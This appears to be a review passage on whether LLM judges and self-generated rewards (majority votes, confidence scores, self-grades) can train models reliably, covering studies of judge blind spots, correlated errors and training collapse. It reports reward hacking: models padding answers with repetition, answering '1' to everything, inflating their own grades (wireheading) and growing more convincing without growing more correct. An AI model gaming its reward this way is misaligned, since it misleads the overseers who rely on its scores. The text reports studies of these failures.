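Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether a judge can recognise a repair. They took 500 difficult queries, such as software problems, mathematics questions and logic puzzles, with answers from o3, an OpenAI model strong enough that they assumed its answers were right. Gemini 3 Flash then made four damaged versions of each answer by reversing cause and effect, leaving out a vital detail, swapping a name or number for a wrong one, or flipping a logical condition. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts deletes every account.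 Human annotators checked 64 of the damaged answers and agreed that 92.2 per cent were wrong.

A model then revised each of the 2,000 damaged answers twice, once with a short, casual complaint of the kind a user might type, explaining how to fix the fault, and once without it. The large model was Gemini 3 Flash and the small one was Qwen3-8B. A grading model compared each revision with the known fix to decide whether the fault had been repaired.

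Finally, a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues focused on the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault, because the judge then has only one correct choice. They also ran the whole procedure on 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs.

| Revising model and data | Fault fixed with feedback | Fault fixed without feedback | Judge chose the only revision that fixed the fault |
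|---|---|---|---|
| Large, planted errors | 95.6% | 86.3% | 54.6% of 205 cases |
| Small, planted errors | 77.9% | 42.7% | 80.8% of 574 cases |
| Large, real conversations | 89% | 70% | 34.0% of 215 cases |
| Small, real conversations | 53% | 26% | 54.0% of 274 cases |

(The small model's rates for planted errors come from the paper's main text. Its tables give 80.8 and 49.2 per cent instead, and the breakdown by type of damage matches the tables. Feedback helps a great deal on either set of figures.)

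Feedback that contains the solution helps, as expected. Complaints that only named the problem also raised the share of repaired faults, by about 6 to 17 percentage points, and a bare "wrong" raised it by 3 to 10. Loops that train on users' messages can therefore get some information from even a curt reaction.

With the large model and planted errors, the judge chose the repaired answer only slightly more than half the time. It chose the answer that was still broken in 39.0 per cent of cases and declared a tie in the remaining 6.3 per cent. A loop that rewarded the judge's choice would have rewarded the broken answer in about two of every five of these comparisons.

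When the judge compared the damaged answers with the undamaged originals, it preferred the original 97 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the type of damage. Even if every failure in that test had been among the 205 hard cases, the judge would still have detected the damage in most of them. It seems to overlook faults when two answers differ in many ways at once, even though it can detect the same faults when nothing else differs.

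Polish may distract the judge. Revisions made with feedback contained more changes of substance, while revisions made without it had a larger share of changes to tone, length and formatting. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also took revisions that had not fixed the fault and had each revised again in two ways, with the complaint and without it. In 123 cases only the version made with the complaint fixed the fault, and the judge chose that version in 34.2 per cent of them.

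They also suspected that a model judges badly when it couldn't have made the repair itself. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge the small model's revisions, again using only the cases where feedback had made the difference. Gemini 3 Flash judged correctly 87.7 per cent of the time on queries where, as a reviser, it had repaired the fault both with and without feedback, and 72.2 per cent of the time on queries where it had needed the feedback.

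That drop of 15.5 points fits the suspicion, but some faults are harder than others for any model, so a judge that had never attempted the repairs might have shown the same drop. The paper doesn't give the size of either group, though the lower-scoring one can't contain more than 205 cases. The judge was also still right 72 per cent of the time, so it has a weakness rather than a complete blind spot.

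The gap in ability between the judge and the model it judges seems to matter a lot. Qwen3-8B judged its own revisions correctly 67.6 per cent of the time, against 80.8 per cent for the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost no advantage, scoring 54.6 per cent against Flash's own 54.4. In a smaller trial on GPT-OSS-20B's revisions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 95.2 per cent of the time. A strong judge can therefore supervise a weak model well, but a company that wants to improve its best model may have no stronger judge to use.

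The 34 per cent figure for real conversations is the lowest, worse than tossing a coin, but it is also the least reliable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had people repeat some of the grading model's decisions about whether a revision had fixed the fault, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations. Real users often say that something is wrong without saying what would be right, so even a person may be unable to tell whether a revision has fixed it.

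The judge's choices are another reason for caution. Across the real conversations, it picked the large model's feedback revision 32.5 per cent of the time. Restricting the data to cases where only that revision was graded as fixing the fault raised this figure to just 34.0 per cent. Either the judge gave almost no weight to the repair, or the grading was too noisy to identify the real repairs. With planted errors, the same restriction doubled the figure from 27.2 to 54.6 per cent, so the judge was evidently responding to something. Nobody checked the judge's comparisons by hand in either setting, because the answers were too long and specialised for people to compare reliably.

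Don-Yehiya and colleagues speculate that judges miss these repairs because user feedback contains information that the model's weights don't. That is likely true of facts about a user's own files or plans, but it's a weaker explanation for the planted errors, given how easily the judge distinguished damaged answers from their originals.

### Judges and their own answers

A model that grades its own work might also favour it. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. The models' self-ratings ranged from 38 per cent lower to 90 per cent higher, but these differences don't show which ratings were right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addressed this problem by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgements of their quality.

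Even a perfect answer key doesn't show why a model acting as judge chose its own wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the questions a model got wrong are also the ones it is least able to judge. It might choose its own answer because it can't tell which answer is right, rather than because the answer is its own.

Researchers re-ran four earlier studies with a control. In each case where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, they replaced it with another model's answer that had also lost to that rival, and asked the judge again. If the judge was just as likely to vote for the replacement, authorship had nothing to do with its vote. Over 37,448 comparisons, 89.6 per cent of the apparent self-preference remained after the swap, so favouritism could explain only the other 10.4 per cent.

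Favouritism varied by model and task. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62 per cent chance of winning on average, compared with about 43 per cent for other models' wrong answers. On competition mathematics, the four Llama models that Roytburg and colleagues tested showed no favouritism, and GPT-4 judged its own poor news summaries more harshly than those of other models. Most of these models are now several generations old. For open-ended tasks, other language models supplied the "correct" verdicts, and they may have biases of their own.

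The control doesn't make self-judging any safer, because the loop rewards a wrong answer that wins, whatever the reason. It does, however, change the remedy, since replacing the judge with a different model of similar ability would remove the favouritism but leave most of the wrong verdicts.

### Adding more judges

If one judge is unreliable, an operator could ask several and take a majority vote. This works very well when the judges make mistakes independently. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether nine models from seven companies do. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or neither, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. If the models had erred independently, their majority vote should have been right about 94 per cent of the time. It was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with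 71.8 per cent for the best single model.

A standard formula from survey statistics converts this loss into a number of votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

The panel of nine judges, with an error correlation of 0.391, was worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding similar judges without limit would raise that only to about 2.6, which is 1 divided by the correlation. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The two models with the most similar errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

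All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of those. Judges making independent errors would have been wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time when they all agreed. An operator who trained only on unanimous verdicts would therefore still train on a good number of errors.

People often disagree about such sentences, so some of these "errors" could be reasonable minority views. But Kohli found that the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. On a separate test, in which judges pick the better of two replies and the right choice is fixed in advance, the panel was worth 1.99 votes, even though its accuracy was 92.7 per cent. Kohli also estimates that panels of ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. This comparison favours people because their own majority defines the right answer, so most of them can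 never be wrong together.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that shared errors persisted across model families and prompt styles. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Forecasting probably exaggerates the problem, though, because an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

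The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers hundreds of models. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33 per cent. Some agreement is natural because some wrong options are more plausible than others, but more accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that trend has continued, today's best models are worse at checking one another than their separate accuracy scores would suggest.

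Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. Models weaker than this judge got inflated scores because the key counted shared mistakes as correct. Stronger models got scores that were too low, since the key marked their correct answers wrong wherever the judge had erred. The second effect would be a particular problem in a successful self-correction loop, because a model that became more accurate than its judge would start losing reward for correct answers.

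### From a fixed test to a moving policy

All these studies test a checker on a fixed set of answers. This can reveal the kinds of fault the checker misses, but the damage in training depends on how easily the policy can produce those faults, as with the official-looking citations in the earlier example. The policy can exploit a judge's bias toward good formatting on almost any query, but it can exploit the judge's failure to catch a wrong date for an obscure treaty on only a handful.

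Some of the errors look like ones a policy could exploit. Gemini 3.1 Pro often passed over a real repair, apparently in favour of general polish. In 51 per cent of the cases where all nine judges in Kohli's panel were wrong, the error was calling two sentences contradictory, although only 16.5 per cent of the pairs were contradictory. A model trained on that panel's votes could earn reward on some pairs by making the same mistake. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training, but they didn't train a model to test this.

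## Training experiments that reward agreement or confidence

Using a checker to reward a model during training shows whether the model learns to exploit the checker's weaknesses. The simplest checker measures how often the model's own answers to a question agree, which requires neither a second model nor an answer key. Most of these experiments use mathematics problems because a program can easily check whether two numerical answers match.

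### Learning from a vote

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) raised hopes for this approach in April 2025. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it to train models on the questions from the same tests that would later evaluate them, without using the answers.

For each question, the model writes 64 solutions. A program extracts the final answer from each, takes the most common one as the label and assigns the usual majority-vote rewards. The GRPO weight update uses only 32 of the 64 solutions, to save computation. When the question comes up again, the updated model generates new solutions, so the label can change.

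Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, rose from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024, an American competition with 30 questions, and from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rose from 48.6 to 63.7 per cent on MATH-500. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already been through reasoning training, still rose from 51.7 to 69.2 per cent on AIME.

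The gains nearly disappeared on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent, while the other five models in the main comparison gained between 1.2 and 4.9 points. Each question has four options, so 29 per cent is close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and a vote among guesses gives a model little to learn from. The pattern also resembles the earlier results on trivia and sudoku, where a model's own checks helped with puzzles but not with facts it didn't know.

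More surprisingly, some trained models beat the majority vote of the models they started from. Under the convergence theorem of He and colleagues, a fully sharpened model can only match that vote on the queries it trains on, but the theorem assumes that the majority answer to each query never changes. In TTRL it did change. As Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AMC, another competition, its single answers and its 16-answer votes both became more accurate. Training on some questions had evidently improved the vote on others. Zuo and colleagues took this as a sign that models could now manage "unbounded lifelong learning" on large datasets.

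A wrong vote also does less harm at first, while the answers still vary, because wrong answers that differ from the vote are correctly given a reward of 0. Suppose a model answers the question about working days in March sixteen times. Six answers say 19, three say 20, which is right, and the other seven are scattered over other wrong numbers. The vote picks 19, so the six answers of 19 wrongly get a 1 and the three answers of 20 wrongly get a 0. The seven scattered answers correctly get a 0, so seven of the sixteen rewards are correct even though the label is wrong. He and colleagues call the share of correct rewards the reward accuracy. It falls to zero on this question if all sixteen answers become 19.

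### Rewarding confidence

A confidence reward does not require a vote, so it could score a logged answer without resampling, whether the answer is an essay or a number. This makes it a better fit than voting when a loop collects one answer per user.

The simplest version multiplies the token probabilities together:

probability reward = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Another version rewards low entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

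entropy at one position = −Σ p log p

entropy reward = −(average entropy over all positions in the answer)

The entropy is 0.69 if two tokens each have a probability of 50 per cent, and 0.06 if one has 99 per cent and the other 1 per cent. Self-certainty, a third version, measures how far the model's probabilities are from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

A model can score better under each formula without improving its answers. The first reward multiplies token probabilities, so it favours a short answer over a carefully argued one. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each multiply to 0.35, while a hundred such tokens multiply to about 0.00003. Entropy is averaged over tokens, so a model can lower it by adding predictable text. If 100 tokens of reasoning have an average entropy of 0.5, adding 300 tokens of a predictably repeated phrase lowers the average to about 0.125. He et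 al. saw both effects in training. The probability reward tended to make answers shorter, and the entropy rewards often led models to pad their answers with repetition.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, which describes the 16-answer vote in the first section, also tested self-certainty as a reward. Training with that reward collapsed in every setting.

### From early gains to the same answer every time

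TTRL trained on small tests. A month later, self-rewarded training (SRT) applied the same reward to much larger problem sets. The researchers used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sampled 32 answers per problem, and compared the results with training on true answers.

SRT's results depended on the training problems. On MATH-12K, a set of 12,000 fairly accessible competition problems, SRT improved scores on four held-out tests about as much as training on true answers did. On AIME exams from 1983 to 2023, it matched or beat training on true answers over ten passes through the data. On DAPO, a harder collection, SRT matched training on true answers at first but then collapsed, while training on true answers continued to improve the model. After 1,200 steps, the SRT model was answering every question with 1, surrounded by incoherent text. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable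 on MATH-12K.

Always answering "1" maximizes the reward, because 32 identical answers agree perfectly whatever the question. The convergence theorem predicts a less severe outcome, in which each question settles on its own most common answer and the model stays right wherever the original vote was right. But all questions share one set of weights, so an update that makes "1" more likely on one problem can make it more likely on others, until it becomes the majority answer where it originally wasn't. This ruined the model here, although changes in the majority answer had helped in TTRL.

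Accounts of the damage differ. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that a majority-vote collapse mostly corrupts the final answer, leaves the reasoning before it fairly orderly, and hardly affects scores on programming and general-knowledge tests. A collapse under self-certainty or entropy rewards lowered those scores as well. The incoherent text in the SRT run is harder to reconcile with the finding that reasoning stays fairly orderly. Perhaps that run had gone further past the point of collapse.

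He et al., a team that included Zuo and several others who had worked on TTRL, then tested whether tuning could prevent the fall in accuracy. They trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 DAPO problems. At first, training on the majority-vote reward matched training on true answers, and beat it on some tests. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The team tuned four settings (sampling temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty and number of answers per problem) across five rewards: majority vote, self-certainty, probability and two forms of entropy. Nearly every run eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings lasted only about 1,000 steps.

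They conclude that the settings affect when a model collapses but not whether it does. The experiments make a good case for this in small models, although not quite every run collapsed, and experiments can't rule out a better recipe. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* provides independent support. Under a majority-vote reward, Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output.

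### One problem at a time

Average scores don't show whether training corrects a model's errors or only makes it more confident in the answers it already favored. To test this, He et al. picked 25 problems at random from MATH-500 and trained the model on each one separately for 100 rounds, using a confidence reward. They tracked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token.

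On 22 of the 25 problems, the model's first choice stayed right or stayed wrong throughout training, which mostly just raised the model's confidence. It changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct. That sample was usually correct on the two problems that improved, even though the model's first choice had been wrong. On the problem that got worse, it alternated between right and wrong.

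So this kind of training does little to correct errors on the problems it uses. But making a model more confident in a wrong answer to one problem sometimes improved its results on others. He and colleagues suggest that the model learns a general tendency to favor the answers it already rates as more likely, which helps wherever those answers are mostly right. A model's score on a held-out test can therefore rise even as it becomes more confident in particular mistakes. In a product, a customer who asks one of the affected questions then gets the wrong answer more often than before.

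### How long a model lasts

If collapse depends mainly on the model, when it happens may be informative. He and colleagues define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which reward accuracy drops below 1 per cent. By then, the model's sampled answers to a question nearly all agree and are almost always wrong. They measured this step for seven models trained with a majority-vote reward and compared it with each model's gain on AIME 2024 from ordinary training on true answers.

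| Model | Model Collapse Step | Gain from training on true answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.1 |

The two columns rise together. A common alternative to the collapse test is to sample many answers without training and see how often at least one is right. With 256 samples, Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly higher on this measure than Qwen3-8B-Base, but Qwen3-8B-Base gained far more from training. With suitable settings, the collapse test also used fewer tokens than a standard full training run, 1.19 billion against 6.66 billion.

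He et al. say that the diagnostic needs no true answers, but they define reward accuracy by comparing each reward with the one the true answer would have earned, so computing it requires those answers. An operator without them could still check whether the model gives identical answers to unrelated questions. That would catch the extreme case from the SRT experiment, but not a model that settles on a different wrong answer to each question.

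An operator would do best to run the test on a copy of the model that nobody will use, because the test trains the model until it fails. The test also gives some reason to expect stronger models to last longer. How much longer is unclear, because the models tested are small ones from 2024 and 2025, and the largest in the collapse experiments here had 14 billion parameters.

### Random rewards and the Qwen problem

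Qwen models lasted longest in that table, and most of the positive results on self-training also come from them. In 2025, researchers found that some Qwen models improved even when the rewards were random. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so it can't have taught the models any mathematics. Training must have brought out something they could already do, perhaps a useful style of working or a habit of putting the answer where the grading program checks.

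If a Qwen model's score rises under a majority-vote reward, part of the rise might have happened with random rewards too, which weakens any claim that rests on one model family. To attribute the rise to the majority vote, an experimenter needs a control run with random rewards, and preferably a test on a model from another company.

Zuo and colleagues cited this work as a reason to test TTRL more widely. On MATH-500, two small Llama models gained 13.8 and 17.7 points, a DeepSeek mathematics model gained 10.1, and two Mistral models gained 10.2 and 5.4. All five improved less than the two Qwen2.5-Math models, which had gained 36.7 and 40.3. On AIME, one of the Mistral models fell from 0.8 per cent to zero.

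*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports worse results from longer training runs, in which only the mathematics-specialised Qwen model improved under majority voting and the others failed. The two papers' results may be compatible, since TTRL trained briefly on the same few questions it used for testing. Both results suggest a developer can't assume that a recipe from the Qwen literature will work on another model.

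### Ways to delay or prevent collapse

The most dependable remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. In the SRT experiments, researchers set aside 1 per cent of the DAPO problems with their true answers and tested the model on them during training. Accuracy on that sample peaked at almost the same step as on the other tests, so a small labelled sample was enough to choose a good stopping point. The sample serves the same purpose as a human audit sample, and someone has to supply the answers. Stopping preserves the loop's gains but prevents further learning.

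Another remedy is to take the vote only once. When the researchers stored the starting model's majority answers and trained against those, training was much more stable and the results were about as good. The model could no longer change the labels by changing its answers. But the starting model's mistakes stayed in the labels, and the majority answers could no longer improve during training, as they had for Zuo and colleagues.

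Training on easier problems also helped. Using only the easiest third of DAPO avoided collapse through three full passes and gave results comparable to training on the whole set with true answers. The researchers could pick those problems without an answer key by choosing the ones on which the model's answers agreed most. The reward soon levelled off at around 0.9, which left little to learn from, and the researchers acknowledge that more training could still lead to collapse.

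Other work tries to improve the vote. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote reduces dozens of answers to one and discards the rest, including correct answers in the minority. *RESTRAIN* weights each answer in proportion to its frequency and penalises all the answers when agreement is weak. RESTRAIN reports gains of up to 140.7 per cent on AIME 2025. Percentages like this are relative to the starting score, so they look large when that score is low. TTRL's headline gain of 211 per cent on AIME 2024, for example, was 27.3 points.

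*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as the label only when agreement is strong, and otherwise focuses on ruling out unlikely answers. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wu, Tan and colleagues report that the right answer is often in the minority on complex reasoning tasks, so voting undervalues it. They propose a self-reflective form of TTRL instead.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, introduces RLER, a method meant to reduce the dependence on a single model. The paper attributes collapse partly to rewards that follow the model's own predictions too closely, and partly to the model over-rewarding wrong answers more than it under-rewards right ones. RLER takes its rewards from an ensemble of models, mixes all-or-nothing scores with graded ones, and uses disagreement between the models to choose what to train on. The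 paper reports more stable training and better reasoning. How much an ensemble can help depends on how different the models' mistakes are. Kohli's panel of nine was worth only about two independent votes, which suggests the benefit may be limited.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers, so that a popular wrong answer can lose the vote. Of these repairs to the vote, only this one can add information that none of the models had, but it works only where a suitable tool exists. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a formal account of when a model's own labels are reliable, so nobody can yet say in advance when to trust the other repairs.

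### Small problem sets and a product's traffic

The number of different problems affects whether training stays stable. He and colleagues trained the same model on sets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so the model saw each problem in the smallest set 600 times and most of those in the largest set only once. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but ended in reward hacking with 512 or more. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

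One explanation is that a model can memorise answers to a few dozen problems without changing much else. After 600 steps, the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. The model still improved on AIME 2024 when He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which nearly all the initial votes were wrong.

Another possible explanation is how the update is calculated. When all the answers to a problem agree, every reward equals the average, so the update is zero and that problem stops changing the model. With a small set, this soon happens for every problem. With a large set, the model keeps encountering problems on which its answers differ, so training continues to push it towards agreement, and it may eventually learn to give the same answer to every problem.

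This would account for much of TTRL's success, since AIME 2024 has only 30 questions. It is less encouraging for a loop that trains on all of a product's traffic, because users bring new questions every day and the loop would never run out of disagreement to remove. This connection is an inference, since none of these experiments used such traffic. Even the most stable runs lasted about 1,000 steps, or 64,000 queries at the experiments' default of 64 per step. A popular assistant could receive that many within an hour.

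Real traffic differs from DAPO in ways that might help. Many everyday questions are easy, and easy problems delayed collapse. Few have a one-number answer, so replying "1" to everyone wouldn't work, though the model might drift towards stock replies that suit almost any question. The boundary between 128 and 512 problems was also found with one small model and one length of training, and will surely differ for others.

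A cautious operator could train on a small batch of queries from one subject, stop when the votes agree, test the result against known answers, and start the next batch from the original weights. Small, specialised sets are the natural use for these rewards, according to He and colleagues. But restarting discards what the model learned from earlier batches, and accumulating that learning was the reason for building a continuous loop.

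## Training experiments that reward the model's own grades

Unlike majority voting, grading works on answers that a program can't compare, so it is the natural choice for a loop that trains on ordinary traffic. The cheapest grader is the model being trained.

### When the grade is the reward

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested the simplest form of this training, in which the model answers a query, grades its own answer from 0 to 1, and receives that grade as its reward. Wireheading means raising a reward by taking control of whatever measures it. The term comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains kept stimulating themselves instead of looking for food.

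A short proof shows why a model in this position gains by cheating. Suppose that the top grade is always available, that honest work earns at most r per round on average, with r below 1, and that each later round counts for γ times as much as the one before. A model that always gives itself the top grade collects

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − γ)

A model that grades honestly once, and gives itself the top grade ever after, collects at most

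r + γ ÷ (1 − γ)

The first total is larger by at least 1 − r. If honest work earns 0.7, each honest grade lowers the total by at least 0.3. This holds for the best possible policy, but training doesn't always find that policy.

Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, adding single digits, and summarising a news article in one sentence. A program scored the summaries by comparing their wording with a reference summary. In one condition, the reward was the true score and the model gave no grade. In another, the model graded itself but the reward was still the true score. In the third, the reward was the model's own grade. The two conditions with grades used the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from whether the grade was used as the reward.

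When Llama was rewarded according to its own grades on the summaries, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while the true score stayed near 0.05. When the true score was the reward, it reached about 0.20. Grade inflation, which Africa and Ting measure as the average grade minus the average true score, was about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews.

When the reward ignored the grades, inflation was still about 0.55 on the summaries, but it was close to zero or negative on the other two tasks. So more than half of the inflation on summaries needed no incentive. Cutting the link between grade and reward removes the pressure to inflate, but that condition didn't reward accurate grades either. An operator who logged those grades as a measure of quality would still have been badly misled.

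Africa and Ting suggest that inflation is worst on ambiguous tasks because honest work earns little reward there. The cap on grades would explain the pattern about as well. No grade can exceed 1, so inflation can't exceed 1 minus the true score. A model that scores 0.05 can inflate its grade by up to 0.95, while one that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can inflate its grade by at most 0.20.

Mistral behaved differently on arithmetic, where it inflated its grades but still got 75 per cent of the sums right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat honest work and inflated grades as two sources of reward that add up. But in this condition the reward was the grade alone, so a right answer earned nothing extra. It seems more likely that Mistral could already add single digits and training did not destroy the skill. Llama's loss on summaries has a similar explanation. While its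 grades were rising, each update also reinforced whatever summary had come before the grade, good or bad.

The experiment is small, with two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, 500 rounds of training and 100 examples per task. It also made cheating very easy, because the models wrote their own rewards. Most loops add at least one step between the answer and the reward by asking for the grade in a separate prompt.

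### Judging in a separate prompt

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to both answer queries and grade its answers. The model scored each answer out of five in a fresh prompt that included a marking guide.

A separate model wrote new queries for each round. The model in training wrote four answers to each query, scored every answer three times and averaged the scores. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other without a separate reward model. The updated model wrote and scored the answers for the next round.

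| Measure | Before self-judged training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings when acting as judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length, relative to the start | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

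The model's win rate doubled and it also became a better judge, which Yuan and colleagues call a kind of virtuous circle. However, most of the improvement in its judging came from training on examples checked against human rankings. Before the stage shown in the table's first column, the model had trained on 1,630 example judgements, kept only where their ranking of answers matched a human one. This raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1 to 78.7 per cent. Two rounds of training on its own judgements added another three points.

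Yuan and colleagues attribute the modest falls in mathematics and factual accuracy to training queries that had little to do with either. The marking guide may also have contributed, because it gave points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, organisation and expertise but had no separate point for correctness. Training on those scores produced answers that GPT-4 judged better and that were more than twice as long, with no gain on tests that have an answer key.

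Length could explain part of the higher win rate, because judges tend to favour longer answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and say they had not studied whether reward hacking could occur in their set-up. They also compared answers to 50 queries by hand, without knowing which model had written them, and the later models again won more often. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) offers a better test, a run of self-rewarding with a control on length, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Over four rounds the win rate rose from 22.9 to 35.5 per cent while answers grew only about 6 per cent longer, so the gains don't depend on padding. They seem to run out, though, since the fourth round added less than one point.

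Yuan and colleagues also had outside help in deciding when to end each round of training. They saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and had Claude 2, another company's model, compare its answers with those of the previous copy, so that they could stop early. The experiment is evidence that a large model can improve its style and helpfulness from its own scores, given a human-trained judge at the start and another model's comparisons during training.

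### Preferences that change from round to round

Smaller models do worse. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, repeated the procedure on Llama models with about 7 billion parameters. When they prompted these models to act as judges, performance fell from the first round. They therefore used a score that needs no prompt:

score = log π(answer | query) under the current model − log π(answer | query) under the original model

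This favours answers that training has already made more probable, so each round reinforces the changes from the last. After two rounds, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 60.4 to 46.6 per cent on easy school science questions and from 48.5 to 34.5 per cent on harder ones. Llama 3's scores hardly changed.

Part of the problem is that DPO requires a preferred answer even when two answers are equally good. The model then has to rank them arbitrarily, and it may reverse the ranking next time. In one published example, a self-rewarded model was asked for the date six weeks after 5 March. The correct answer is 16 April, but the model answered 5 April and ranked that answer first among its candidates. The next version of the model ranked the same answer third.

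CREAM uses this instability as a warning. The current model and the previous one both rank the candidate answers, and the method computes C, the share of answer pairs that both put in the same order. The training loss then becomes

C × loss if the preferred answer wins + (1 − C) × loss if the other answer wins

If the two models agree completely, C is 1 and training proceeds as usual. If C is 0.5, the two terms have equal and opposite effects, and the policy learns to treat the answers as equally good. In plain self-rewarding on Llama 3, C was 0.39 after the first round and 0.46 after the second, so successive versions agreed less often than they would have by chance. With the correction, C was 0.73 after the first round and 0.92 after the second.

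The consistency correction stopped the damage, and Llama 2 finished at 62.1 per cent on the easy science questions, slightly above where it began. When a separate reward model, helped by the known answers, chose the preferences instead, Llama 2 reached 71.7 per cent. Llama 3 gained more from the correction. Its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 78.4 to 81.7 per cent, but finished at 76.0 per cent with the outside reward model.

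C has two limitations. The method averages it over all the queries in a round, so it weakens every preference by the same amount instead of targeting the doubtful ones. A model that makes the same mistake in both rounds also gets a perfect consistency score. Even with the correction, the rankings were right at most about 70 per cent of the time.

Other papers try to improve the judgements. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly at mathematics, and has the model judge each step of a solution. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) looks for agreement between different ways of getting a preference from the same model, such as a prompted score and the probability-based score above. *Grad2Reward* (2026) reports that, on four sets of medical and scientific questions, a policy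 with 1.5 billion parameters learned nearly as well from its own judgements as from those of models with up to 30 billion. That is surprisingly good for such a small judge, and hard to reconcile with the findings on Llama 2. How a method turns judgements into rewards probably matters as much as the judge's size.

### More convincing wrong answers

A rising win rate cannot show whether wrong answers have become rarer or only more persuasive. To distinguish the two, Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran a similar loop on school mathematics problems and hid the true answers from both policy and judge. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each problem, judged them itself, and was trained with DPO on pairs in which it had accepted one and rejected the other.

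During training, the judge's pass rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while true accuracy went from 21 to 20 per cent. The pass rate stayed flat in an otherwise identical run that rewarded matches with the true answer, so rewarding the judge's verdict caused the inflation.

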